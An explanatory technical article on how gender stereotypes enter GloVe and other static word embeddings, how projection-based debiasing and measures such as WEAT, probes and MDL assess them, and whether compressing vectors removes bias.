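# Debiasing GloVe and other word embeddings by compression and projection

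## Word vectors and how stereotypes enter them

A word vector is a list of numbers, usually 50 to 300, that represents one word. A word embedding is a set of these vectors, one for each word in a vocabulary. Programs that sort documents, rank search results or find names in text take word vectors as input because words with similar meanings have similar vectors, which lets the programs compare words by meaning instead of spelling. GloVe, word2vec and fastText produce static embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every sentence, while later language models compute a new vector each time a word occurs. Static embeddings remain in use in 2025 and 2026 where processor time, memory or hardware is scarce, as *StaRSE* (2026) notes, and in research that needs exactly one vector per word, such as the text analysis in *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation*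 (2026).

An algorithm learns the numbers in a word vector from a large body of text, and it learns the stereotypes in that text too. For example, vectors learned from news articles place *nurse* nearer to *she* than to *he*, and *captain* nearer to *he* than to *she*. Debiasing tries to remove such associations from an embedding. Many of the methods work on finished vectors and discard part of what they encode, so it helps to know first how the vectors are learned.

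### From counts to vectors

*GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014), short for Global Vectors, starts from a table of counts. For each word in the text, the program counts the words up to ten places to its left and right. A neighbour d places away adds 1/d to the count, so an adjacent word adds 1 and a word ten places away adds 1/10. The entry Xᵢⱼ is the total for word j around every occurrence of word i.

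The ratios of these counts carry the useful information. In a corpus of 6 billion words, *solid* makes up 0.019 percent of the neighbours of *ice* and 0.0022 percent of the neighbours of *steam*, a ratio of 8.9. The ratio is 0.085 for *gas*, 1.36 for *water*, which is related to both, and 0.96 for *fashion*, which is related to neither. Words with ratios far from one distinguish *ice* from *steam*.

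Pennington and colleagues wanted the differences between vectors to reproduce such ratios. They give every word a vector w, and a second vector c for its role as somebody else's neighbour, and look for numbers such that

wᵢ · cⱼ + aᵢ + bⱼ ≈ log Xᵢⱼ

The dot stands for the dot product, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. The offsets aᵢ and bⱼ are single numbers that account for how common each word is overall. The literature calls them bias terms, in a statistical sense unrelated to stereotypes. If we subtract the equation for *steam* from the equation for *ice*, the right-hand side becomes the logarithm of the ratio, apart from a term for word frequency. The vector *ice* − *steam* should therefore have a dot product of about 2.2 with the context vector of *solid*, about −2.5 with that of *gas*, and close to zero with that of *fashion*.

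Vectors of 300 numbers cannot satisfy this for every pair of words in a vocabulary of 400,000, so GloVe minimises a weighted sum of squared errors:

J = Σᵢⱼ f(Xᵢⱼ) (wᵢ · cⱼ + aᵢ + bⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)²

The bracket is the error for one pair, and the sum runs over all pairs. The function f weights each error. For a pair with count X, it equals (X/100)^(3/4) if X is below 100 and 1 otherwise. Rare pairs get low weights because they are mostly noise. A count of 1 gives a weight of 0.03, and a count of 10 gives 0.18. The ceiling of 1 stops words like *the* from dominating. Pairs that never occur together have weight zero, which also avoids the logarithm of zero. Training starts from random numbers and adjusts them step by step until J stops falling. The published vector for each word is the sum of its w and its c.

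### Cosine similarity and analogies

The usual measure of how close two words are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where |u| is the length of u. The value is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, which gives 24/25 = 0.96.

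Analogies also use differences between vectors. To complete "man is to king as woman is to ...", a program computes *king* − *man* + *woman* and returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result, here *queen*. With GloVe vectors trained on 42 billion words of web text, this method got 75 percent of 19,544 such questions right, most of them about things like capitals and verb forms. Accuracy barely changed when *A New Pair of GloVes* (Carlson, Bauer and Manning, 2025) retrained GloVe on a 2024 copy of Wikipedia plus newswire. The new 300-number vectors scored 71.8 percent on this kind of test, compared with 71.7 percent for their 2014 counterparts.

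The same arithmetic made bias in embeddings famous. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) takes its title from an analogy completed using vectors trained on Google News. The example is weaker evidence than it looks. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, point out that the standard code never returns a word that already appears in the question, so it cannot produce "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor", whatever the vectors hold. When they removed this rule, the answers for "woman" became *doctor* and *computer programmer*. These answers don't show that the vectors are unbiased, either. Without the rule, accuracy on ordinary analogies fell from 74 to 21 percent, mostly because the program returned the second word of the question ("man is to king as woman is to king"). Single analogies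 are therefore poor evidence for or against bias, and the positions of many words together are better evidence.

### Occupations between *he* and *she*

Bolukbasi and colleagues used the Google News embedding, which word2vec had learned by predicting words from their neighbours. They subtracted the vector of *he* from the vector of *she* and computed how far each of several hundred occupation words points along the difference. *Homemaker*, *nurse*, *receptionist* and *librarian* were at the female end, and *maestro*, *skipper*, *protege* and *philosopher* were at the male end. The sign of bias in a word like *nurse* is a difference between its distances to *woman* and to *man*. Closeness to *woman* alone does not show bias, because all three are words for people and *nurse* is also fairly close to *man*.

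American crowd workers rated how stereotyped the same occupations are, and their ratings correlated with the positions at 0.51. A GloVe embedding trained on web pages ordered the occupations much as the Google News vectors did (a rank correlation of 0.81), so the pattern does not depend on one algorithm or one collection of text.

GloVe can pick up stereotypes because its objective fits word vectors to co-occurrence counts. *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of *mother* and *nurse*. If the two words often occur together, training draws their vectors together. A large count for the pair raises log X, and once the offsets have accounted for how common each word is, only a larger dot product will reduce the error. The comparison between *ice* and *steam* also works for *she* and *he*. The vector *she* − *he* acquires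 a positive dot product with the context vector of every word that occurs relatively more often near *she*, such as *sister* and quite possibly *nurse*. The objective has one term per pair of words, and nothing in it distinguishes a fact about language from a fact about employment or from a prejudice.

Direct pairings with gendered words only partly explain where a word's vector ends up. Bolukbasi and colleagues observe that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", because people tend not to state the expected gender, yet *nurse* still ends up on the female side. A word's vector summarises all its neighbours, and *nurse* shares many neighbours with *she*. *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence* (Rekabsaz, West and colleagues, 2018) traces which neighbours matter in word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia. *Midwife*, *matron* and *nursing*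 did most to pull *nurse* towards the female side, while *enlisted*, *surgeon* and *sergeant* pulled the other way. Several of these words relate to medicine or the army as much as to gender. Rekabsaz and colleagues recommend measuring bias only from direct co-occurrence with words such as *she* and *woman*, without counting shared neighbours. Their results support this for word2vec, where the direct measure correlated slightly better with women's share of 40 American occupations (0.61 against 0.57), but not for GloVe, where it correlated slightly worse (0.57 against 0.61).

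Such correlations with real employment mean that part of what looks like stereotype is accurate. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, the paper that introduced the association test WEAT, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) compared 50 occupation words with eight female words (*woman*, *sister*, *her* and so on) and eight male ones in GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text. The difference in cosine similarity correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women among American workers in those jobs. That figure is at the high end. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) reports 0.57 for 62 occupations in the United Kingdom, close to the values that Rekabsaz and colleagues found on Wikipedia, so the strength of the link varies considerably with the text and the list of jobs. An accurate association can still do harm. Bolukbasi and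 colleagues imagine a search engine that ranks two student web pages, identical except for the names John and Mary. If *computer science* lies closer to male names, John's page ranks first, although the share of women in the field does not justify ranking it higher.

### Gendered by definition, gendered by association

*Queen* and *sister* refer to women by definition, so an embedding that placed them midway between *he* and *she* would lose part of their meaning. *Nurse* and *programmer* apply to anyone who does the job, and any gender in their vectors comes from association alone. Debiasing should remove gender from words like *nurse* and keep it in words like *queen*, so most methods need a list to separate the two groups.

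To list the gendered words, Bolukbasi and colleagues took 26,377 common words, kept those whose dictionary definition contained a word like *female*, *man* or *daughter*, and went through the result by hand. That left 218 words gendered by definition. They then trained a classifier on this list to extend it to 6,449 of the 3 million entries in the full Google News embedding, and treated everything else as neutral. Some words are harder to classify than *queen*, which is gendered, or *nurse*, which is neutral. The 218 include *beard*, *deer* and *lion*. Clothes count as neutral because people of any gender may wear them. *Nursing* is neutral as a profession and gendered when it means breastfeeding, but a static embedding has only one vector for both. They call the choice of words partly subjective and recommend fitting the list to the application.

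### The gender direction

The difference *she* − *he* is one noisy estimate of the gender direction in the vector space. Other pairs give different estimates because words have other meanings and each pair has its own associations. *Man* is also a verb, for example, and *grandfather* can mean exempting someone from a new regulation. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined ten pairs: *she* and *he*, *her* and *his*, *woman* and *man*, *Mary* and *John*, *herself* and *himself*, *daughter* and *son*, *mother* and *father*, *gal* and *guy*, *girl* and *boy*, *female* and *male*. The ten differences are not parallel, because the paired words differ in more than gender, so the task is to find the direction the differences have most in common.

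Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of points spreads out most, then the direction at right angles to the first with the most remaining spread, and so on. For example, suppose that word vectors have only two numbers and that, after subtracting the midpoint of each pair from both of its vectors, *she* lies at (2, 1), *he* at (−2, −1), *woman* at (1, 2) and *man* at (−1, −2). These four points spread out most along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71), which accounts for 90 percent of their variance, and the other diagonal accounts for the remaining 10 percent. With the ten real pairs in 300 dimensions, the first component also explained most of the variance, and far more than the second. Ten random vectors showed no such gap between the first two components. The first component, scaled to length 1, is the gender direction g.

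The same method can be applied to other attributes. Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) used it in *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings after SCM-based intersectional bias* to build one direction for warmth and one for competence, each from fifteen pairs of opposites such as *sociable* and *unsociable*.

Once there is a direction, there is something to remove. The dot product w · g is the component of a word along the gender direction, and (w · g)g is the part of the vector that lies in that direction. Projection sets this part to zero:

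w′ = w − (w · g)g

In the two-number example, let *nurse* be (3, 1). Its component along g is 2.8, and projection subtracts the part in the gender direction, (2, 2), leaving (1, −1). Let *programmer* be (−3, 1). Its component is −1.4, on the male side, and projection leaves (−2, 2). After projection, neither word leans towards *she* or *he*.

Projection also lowers the rank, which is the number of independent directions in a set of vectors. Before projection, the vectors for *nurse* and *programmer* had rank two because neither was a multiple of the other. Afterwards, (−2, 2) is −2 times (1, −1), so both vectors lie on one line and the rank is one. In a 300-dimensional embedding, projecting every word lowers the rank only from 300 to 299, and each vector still has 300 entries. Projection removes all differences between the words along g, including any that are not stereotypes.

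Whether discarding part of a finished word vector can remove a stereotype and keep the word's meaning depends on where the stereotype is encoded. It may be confined to a few directions that hold little else, or spread across the same numbers as the meaning.

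## How bias in word vectors is measured

Researchers judge a debiasing method by comparing the embedding before and after, measuring how much gender association remains and how much other meaning survives. Gender association can take several forms. In direct bias, words that should be neutral point along the gender direction. In associative bias, one set of words lies closer to male terms than another set does. Gender may also be recoverable, meaning that a program can predict from a vector whether its word is labeled male or female. The same vectors can appear unbiased by one of these measures and biased by another.

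### Direct bias

Bolukbasi and colleagues define direct bias as an average over the set N of words that should be neutral:

DirectBias = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|ᶜ

Here |N| is the number of words in the set and g is the gender direction. Taking absolute values stops female-leaning and male-leaning words from cancelling out. The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. With c = 1, the formula gives the average absolute cosine. With c = 0, any word with the slightest component along g counts as fully biased, which might suit uses such as college admissions, where even a small preference is unacceptable. In the two-number example with g = (0.71, 0.71), *nurse* at (3, 1) has a cosine of 0.89 with g and *programmer* at (−3, 1) has −0.45, so their direct bias with c = 1 is 0.67, which projection reduces to zero.

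For 327 occupation words in the Google News embedding, direct bias with c = 1 was 0.08. Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude that many occupations have a substantial component along g. But two random directions in 300 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.05, so the average occupation is not far above chance. The average also gives little information about the strongly gendered words at either end.

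Direct bias also works only if g is the right direction. In *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*, Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) construct a case where it is not. Two female words lie at (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), and their male partners lie at (1, −2) and (1, 2). Both female words are on the left and both male words are on the right, but the four points spread out more vertically than horizontally, so principal component analysis returns the vertical direction. A word at (0, 1) is on average equally close to the male and female words, yet its direct bias is 1, the maximum. A word at (1, 0) is closer to both male words than to either female word, but its direct bias is 0.

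Schröder and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in the language model BERT, whose vectors vary with the sentence. Two atypical pairs in a list of 25 gendered word pairs largely determined the first component. The ten pairs used on Google News have one clearly dominant component, so the problem is less likely there. Anyone with a new list of pairs can check for the problem by comparing the difference vectors with one another.

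Associations between neutral words escape the formula altogether. In the Google News embedding, *receptionist* is closer to *softball* than to *football*, possibly because both *receptionist* and *softball* have female associations. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this indirect bias and estimate how much of a similarity comes from g:

β(w, v) = (cos(w, v) − cos(w′, v′)) / cos(w, v)

where w′ and v′ are the two vectors after projection. The gender share is 67 percent for *receptionist* and *softball* but −1 percent for *pitcher* and *softball*, which are similar for reasons unrelated to gender.

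### Associative bias and WEAT

WEAT needs no gender direction. Caliskan and colleagues modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort pairs of concepts and treat faster sorting as a sign of closer association. WEAT replaces reaction time with cosine similarity. It takes two sets of target words, for example career words X and family words Y, and two sets of attribute words, for example male names A and female names B. The association of one word w is

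s(w) = (mean cosine of w with the words in A) − (mean cosine of w with the words in B)

The test statistic is the sum of s over X minus the sum of s over Y. The effect size puts the difference on a standard scale:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

Suppose *executive* has an average cosine of 0.30 with the male names and 0.18 with the female names, so that s is 0.12. Let s be 0.04 for *salary*, −0.04 for *home* and −0.12 for *family*. The career words average 0.08 and the family words −0.08, a difference of 0.16. Dividing this by the standard deviation of the four values, 0.089, gives d = 1.79. Schröder and colleagues prove that d always lies between −2 and 2, and that it reaches an extreme only when all the words in X share one value of s and all the words in Y share another. Some studies, such as *Understanding the Origins of Bias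 in Word Embeddings* (2018), divide by the slightly larger sample standard deviation, which gives 1.55 here.

A permutation test then compares the real split of the target words with random splits of the same words. There are six ways to split four words into a first pair and a second pair. The test statistic is 0.32 for the real split and 0.16, 0, 0, −0.16 and −0.32 for the others. Only the real split reaches 0.32, so the p-value is one in six, or 0.17, and the result is not significant. The original definition counts only splits that exceed the real one, which makes little difference with longer lists. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) warns that a large effect size does not guarantee significance. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) justifies the test on the grounds that an effect size may be an artefact of how vectors happen to lie in the space.

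Eight words on each side give 12,870 splits, and 25 give more than 100 trillion. The original WEAT program therefore drew 100,000 random splits, fitted a normal curve to their scores and read the p-value from the curve's tail, according to the supplementary materials for *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*.

An early draft of the WEAT paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), reports effect sizes in GloVe of 1.81 for career and family words with male and female names, 1.24 for science and arts, and 1.06 for mathematics and arts. It also reports 1.50 for flowers and insects with pleasant and unpleasant words, a comparison made to check that the test detects associations nobody disputes.

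### How far to trust a WEAT score

The effect size does not depend on the scale of the associations. If all four values of s in the example are divided by ten, the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor, so d is still 1.79. A method that weakened every association by 90 percent would therefore appear to have no effect. If a method made every association exactly equal, the formula would divide zero by zero. With only one word in each target set, d is 2 or −2 however small the difference between the two associations, unless they are equal.

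A score of zero can also hide bias. Let s be 0.12 for *executive* and *home*, and −0.12 for *salary* and *family*. Both sets average zero, so d is zero, although every word has a strong association with one gender. Schröder and colleagues found a related failure when they scored stereotypically male and female job titles in DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. A shorter list of titles separated the two groups more clearly than a longer one, but its effect size was lower. They conclude that WEAT can confirm a bias but is unsuitable for measuring its size, and that a low score cannot prove there is no bias. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), however, cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

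The result also depends on which words are tested. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues compared European American and African American names with two published lists of pleasant and unpleasant words, and got effect sizes of 1.50 with one list and 1.28 with the other. This difference can be much larger after debiasing, enough to reverse a paper's conclusion about whether the method worked. In *Word Embeddings via Causal Inference*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2021) applied hard debiasing, Bolukbasi and colleagues' full method, to GloVe. This method projects neutral words off the gender direction and adjusts pairs such as *grandmother* and *grandfather* so that every neutral word is equally far from both. The effect size fell from 0.99 to −0.10 for science and art words, but only from 1.91 to 1.69 for career and family words.

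Word frequency limits which word lists can be used. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues dropped African American names that were too rare in the text, then deleted the same number of European American names at random to keep the sets equal, so their scores describe only common names. Rare words also have noisier vectors, which tends to lower the effect size by increasing the spread of s in the denominator. Some of the difference between two WEAT scores may therefore come from how common the words are.

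### The Embedding Coherence Test

Dev and Phillips (2019) proposed the Embedding Coherence Test in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*. The test averages the vectors of a set of male words and, separately, those of their female counterparts. It then ranks a list of occupations by cosine similarity to each average and computes the correlation between the two rankings. A score of 1 means that the order is the same. Because the test compares only the order, an embedding in which every occupation lay equally far towards the male side would also score 1.

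On GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia, projecting every word off the gender direction raised the score from 0.798 to 0.996, close to perfect. WEAT on career and family words fell only from 1.62 to 1.23. The first score was so high largely because the word pairs that defined the gender direction also supplied the test's male and female averages. When Dev and Phillips used first names for the averages instead, the same projection scored 0.935. When they also used names to define the direction, the score was 0.999 with averages from names and 0.943 with averages from the word pairs.

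The direction from names and the direction from word pairs had a dot product of 0.81, where 1 would mean that they coincide. Projecting out one of them leaves about 59 percent of the other's length. A word with no direct bias can therefore still be associated with names, even in two dimensions. After projection, *nurse* lies at (1, −1) and has no direct bias. If *Amy* lies at (2, 0) and *Paul* at (−2, 0), *nurse* has a cosine of 0.71 with *Amy* and −0.71 with *Paul*, so a WEAT that uses these names would still detect an association.

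### Probes

A probe is a classifier that researchers train on some of the vectors to predict a gender label and then test on the rest. With equal numbers of male and female labels, guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a vector's entries and outputs "female" if the sum passes a threshold, so the boundary between the two labels is flat. A non-linear probe, usually a small neural network, can draw curved or broken boundaries.

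The difference matters when no straight line separates the labels. Suppose that male-labelled words cluster near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and female-labelled words near (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A neural network can still separate them by learning the rule "female if the two entries have opposite signs". INLP is a debiasing method that projects out many directions in turn until linear classifiers can only guess the labels. *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2022) reports that a neural network still recovered the labels from GloVe vectors with 86.3 percent accuracy after INLP.

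### Minimum description length

Minimum description length (MDL) measures how easily a probe can extract gender from the vectors, which accuracy does not show. It treats prediction as sending a message. A sender has the vectors and gender labels of 1,000 words and must send the labels to a receiver who has only the vectors. If the vectors contain no information about gender, each label takes one bit, or 1,000 bits in total. If they do, the sender can use a probe to send fewer bits. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is 0.15 bits when p is 0.9.

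One way to do this is to send the labels in batches. The sender transmits the first 100 labels at one bit each, and both sides train the same probe on them. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on each remaining word, the other 900 labels take 137 bits, for a total of 237. If another embedding's probe needs 800 labels to reach the same quality, the total is about 830 bits. Both embeddings could have the same final accuracy, but gender is much harder to extract from the second. The code length is the measure, and a higher value after debiasing is better.

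Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi report an MDL of 0.1 for the original GloVe vectors and 8.6 after INLP. MDL values depend on the number of labels and the type of probe, so they can be compared only within one experiment.

### Where the gender labels come from

Training a probe requires words labelled by bias, but no dictionary provides these labels, so the usual GloVe test set derives them from the GloVe vectors themselves. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, following the study that introduced INLP, start with the 150,000 most common words and compute the gender direction. They label the 7,500 words with the largest projections onto one side of this direction as male-biased, the 7,500 with the largest projections onto the other side as female-biased, and 7,500 with small projections as neutral.

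The evaluation is partly circular because the male and female labels come from a threshold on w · g, which is itself a linear probe. A linear probe on the original vectors is therefore bound to reach an accuracy near 100 percent and a very low MDL, so neither result is evidence of stereotypes.

The results after debiasing are more informative. If a probe still recovers the labels after g is removed, other directions must predict a word's old position along g. If it fails, the vectors no longer encode that position, but they might still encode stereotypes that g never captured. A test with labels from another source, such as crowd ratings, could detect those stereotypes.

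There is some evidence that the labels agree with human judgement. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers for words gendered by definition and words gendered by stereotype, and kept the 100 most frequent suggestions of each type, half male and half female. In the Google News embedding, 92 percent of the first list and 89 percent of the second had vectors closer to the pronoun of the expected gender, *she* or *he*. But these words came readily to mind as gendered, and agreement is probably weaker for words thousands of places down a ranking. Even at the top of a ranking, a projection can pick up names and noise as well as definitions and stereotypes. The most gendered words in Dev and Phillips's embedding included *himself*, *jessica*, *motherhood*, *seductive* and the misspelling *suceeded*.

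### Different results from the same vectors

Ding and colleagues applied several bias measures to the same GloVe vectors before and after hard debiasing. As a probe, they trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, on 1,000 of the 5,000 most gendered words and tested it on the other 4,000. They also counted the male-biased and female-biased words among each word's 100 nearest neighbours and correlated the result with the word's projection on the gender direction.

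| Measure | GloVe | After hard debiasing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average absolute projection on the gender direction | 0.0375 | 0.0007 |
| WEAT effect size, science and art | 0.99 | −0.10 |
| WEAT effect size, career and family | 1.91 | 1.69 |
| Probe accuracy | 99.8% | 90.7% |
| Correlation between neighbours and projection | 0.77 | 0.69 |

Direct bias (the first row) was bound to fall, and it fell by 98 percent, because hard debiasing removes the component it measures. The probe and the neighbour measure use the rest of the vector, where words with similar stereotypes still cluster together. Projection methods therefore get their best result on direct bias, and they need to be tested with at least one measure that does not depend on the same direction. None of these measures necessarily predicts unfair behaviour in a finished system.

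### Measuring what survives

Setting every vector to zero would remove all gender bias but make the embedding useless, so studies also measure how well the debiased vectors still capture word meaning. The most common test uses WordSim-353, a list of 353 word pairs that people have rated for similarity. Researchers compute the cosine similarity between the two vectors in each pair and report the rank correlation between these similarities and the human ratings.

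The correlation for unmodified GloVe was 0.620 in Ding and colleagues' study, 0.637 in Dev and Phillips's and 0.695 in Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi's. The studies used different GloVe vectors, so comparisons across papers are unreliable. The measured effect of a single method also varies: hard debiasing lowered the correlation from 0.637 to 0.537 for Dev and Phillips, but left it at 0.621 for Ding and colleagues. With 353 pairs, a correlation of this size has a standard error of about 0.03. Comparing two embeddings on the same pairs is more precise than that, but a change of 0.01, like the one Dev and Phillips found after simple projection, is still too small to be strong evidence. A causal method that Ding and colleagues developed raised the correlation from 0.620 to 0.686, so the score does not simply measure how much of the original embedding is left.

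Neighbour overlap is the share of a word's k nearest neighbours that remain among its k nearest after debiasing. If four of the five nearest neighbours of *nurse* remain, the overlap is 0.8. *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2023) uses a score of this kind and reports that its erasure method loses some of the original information. The paper describes how much distortion complete erasure requires as an open question. Overlap is hard to interpret because debiasing is meant to change some neighbours. If *receptionist* was close to *nurse* partly because of gender, a good method may push it off the list, and a perfect overlap would mean that indirect bias had survived intact.

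Rank counts the independent directions that remain. It doesn't measure meaning, since a table of random numbers would normally have full rank and contain no meaning. INLP left GloVe with a rank of 210 out of 300. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi's own method, FaRM, left 247, which they interpret as keeping more information. Showing whether the vectors are still useful requires a similarity test such as WordSim-353, on which FaRM's correlation fell from 0.695 to 0.503.

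### Should indicator tasks replace probes?

Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Is Probing All You Need?*, argue that probes should not be the main test because a probe's accuracy reflects the classifier as well as the vectors. A simple probe misses complicated patterns, while a powerful enough one, given enough training data, can learn almost any labelling, whatever the vectors encode. Researchers have proposed remedies, such as checking that the probe fails on random labels or reporting MDL, but Levy and colleagues think these do not remove the trade-off. They prefer what they call indicator tasks, which query the vectors directly without training a classifier. WEAT and the neighbour correlation are both tasks of this kind.

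Their main experiment used vectors from BERT. They labelled 10,000 vectors as masculine and 10,000 as feminine by projection, and then applied RLACE, a method that searches for the directions most useful to a linear classifier and projects them out. The accuracy of a linear probe fell from 99.95 to 48.7 percent, slightly worse than guessing, which on its own would have suggested that the debiasing had fully succeeded. But the WEAT effect size for career and family words fell only from 1.17 to 1.13, and the neighbour correlation only from 0.638 to 0.601.

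A second experiment removed grammatical features such as tense and number, using two variants of INLP. The stepwise variant projected the vectors after each feature, while the other calculated all the projections before applying any. In English, probes scored an average of 46 after stepwise removal and 64 after the other variant, where a lower score means better erasure. The indicator task used sets of four words such as *walked*, *hiked*, *strolling* and *bumped*, where *strolling* differs in grammatical form and *bumped* differs in meaning. Before erasure, cosine similarity identified the word with the odd meaning in 77 percent of sets. This fell to 41 percent after stepwise removal and rose to 89 percent with the other variant. Stepwise removal had damaged meaning as well as grammar, and probes trained to predict grammar could not detect the damage to meaning.

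These results are strong evidence against relying on a linear probe alone, but weaker evidence against probes in general. RLACE targets linear classifiers, so the linear probe's failure was predictable, and Levy and colleagues did not try a non-linear probe on the same vectors. They object that a more complex probe would be harder to interpret. But a neural network recovered gender after INLP, which shows that such a probe can find information that a linear method leaves behind. In the grammar experiment, a similarity test alongside the probes would probably have revealed the damage to meaning.

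WEAT's effect size does not depend on the scale of the associations it measures, so a drop from 1.17 to 1.13 could accompany a large reduction in them. The neighbour correlation does not have this flaw and is the better evidence here, although its labels come from the same projection as the probe's. Indicator tasks like these need no training, but their results can still depend on choices such as the word lists. With lists for art, mathematics and science, WEAT showed no bias in the same BERT vectors even before debiasing.

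Levy and colleagues recommend reporting indicator tasks alongside probes. They concede that indicators may miss a linear separation that a probe would find, that designing a good indicator takes more ingenuity, and that for both kinds of test it is unclear how to interpret a score on its own. Probes are also worth keeping because a system that sorts biographies or ranks job applicants is often itself a trained classifier, and it can use any pattern in the vectors that helps it fit its training data, including patterns that no word list anticipates. A probe that succeeds on words held back from training proves that such a pattern exists, while a failure shows only that this classifier did not find one with this amount of data.

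## What making vectors or models smaller does to bias

"Compression" can mean four different operations on word vectors and the systems that use them. An algorithm can learn shorter vectors from the start, with 50 numbers per word instead of 300. Principal component analysis can shorten vectors after training. A neural network can encode each item of data as a short string of bits, from which another network rebuilds it. And engineers can shrink the model that takes the vectors as input, without changing the vectors. In their usual form, none of these operations uses gender labels or other information about which words or directions relate to gender. If one of them removed bias anyway, researchers could avoid the work of choosing word lists and finding a gender direction.

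### Is bias dispensable detail?

The argument that compression should remove bias runs as follows:

1. Bias is dispensable detail. Vectors and models can lose it and still do their job.
2. Compression discards dispensable detail.
3. Therefore compression removes bias.

Embeddings contain dispensable detail. *On Dimensional Linguistic Properties of the Word Embedding Space* (2019) reports that pretrained vectors reach nearly their full performance on word similarity and sentence classification with well under all of their principal components. This doesn't show that bias is part of the dispensable detail, and even if it is, a procedure that removes only some of that detail may leave the bias in place.

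The larger problem is that compression can preserve a stereotype even when people who sort documents or rank search results don't need it. Compression discards whatever it can drop with little harm to its own objective, such as rebuilding the data accurately. A stereotype can matter to that objective because GloVe fits its vectors to co-occurrence counts, and an association that runs through thousands of words helps explain many of those counts. Compression tends to keep broad patterns like this, because one direction can serve many words, and to lose the exceptions.

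Xu and Hu (2022) describe the same disagreement about language models in *Can Model Compression Improve NLP Fairness?* One hypothesis is that large models memorise the undesirable parts of their training text and smaller ones lose them. The other is that a smaller model simplifies its reasoning, ignores under-represented cases and relies more on stereotypes. Both are plausible, and which one holds may depend on the compression procedure.

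### Shortening finished vectors

To shorten an embedding, a program runs principal component analysis on the whole vocabulary instead of on pairs of gendered words. It keeps, say, the first 150 components and replaces each vector with its coordinates along them. The shorter vectors still encode gender if words differ enough along the gender direction compared with other directions.

Suppose an embedding has four directions with variances 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, and the one with variance 2 is gender. Keeping the top two gives:

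| Direction | Variance | Share before | Share after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 4 | 53% | 67% |
| Gender | 2 | 27% | 33% |
| Third | 1 | 13% | dropped |
| Fourth | 0.5 | 7% | dropped |

The reduced vectors have half as many coordinates, and gender makes up a larger share of what is left. Direct bias also rises, because each vector gets shorter but keeps its full gender component. For a word with typical coordinates (2, 1.41, 1, 0.71), the cosine with the gender direction rises from 0.52 to 0.58. If gender had been the direction with variance 0.5, the same procedure would have removed it completely.

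A real gender direction probably doesn't line up with a single principal component. Suppose instead that it lies halfway between the directions with variances 2 and 1. Keeping only the top two components then removes part of it, but a word's remaining second coordinate still correlates at 0.82 with its old position along the gender direction, so a linear probe could recover much of that position. In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) found that associative bias in GloVe, word2vec and fastText is spread over many directions, so dropping the smallest components is even less likely to remove it.

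In GloVe, high-variance directions seem to make debiasing less effective. In *Double-Hard Debias*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) tried removing each leading principal component before applying hard debiasing, then tested how well a clustering program could still separate 500 male-biased words from 500 female-biased ones. With vectors trained on Wikipedia, removing the second component made the two groups much harder to separate. They attribute this to word frequency, which the leading components partly encode, and which distorts the estimate of the gender direction. The second component therefore need not be gender itself, but ordinary reduction with principal component analysis would have kept it.

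Some reduction methods do discard the dominant directions. *Simple and Effective Dimensionality Reduction for Word Embeddings* (2017) reduces GloVe vectors from 300 numbers to 150 and removes the most dominant directions both before and after the reduction. If gender lay largely in those directions, this method would weaken it, but for the opposite reason to the one in the argument, because the method discards what varies most. *On Dimensional Linguistic Properties of the Word Embedding Space* reports that removing those directions helps mainly with similarity tests and lowers performance in sentence classification and machine translation.

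### Training shorter vectors

Training a new embedding with fewer dimensions differs from compressing an existing one, because the algorithm starts again and can distribute what it learns differently across the dimensions. It also changes the scale of direct bias scores. The average absolute cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is about √(2/(πd)), which is 0.05 for 300 dimensions and 0.11 for 50. Neutral words in an embedding with fewer dimensions will therefore appear to lean further towards one gender by chance alone.

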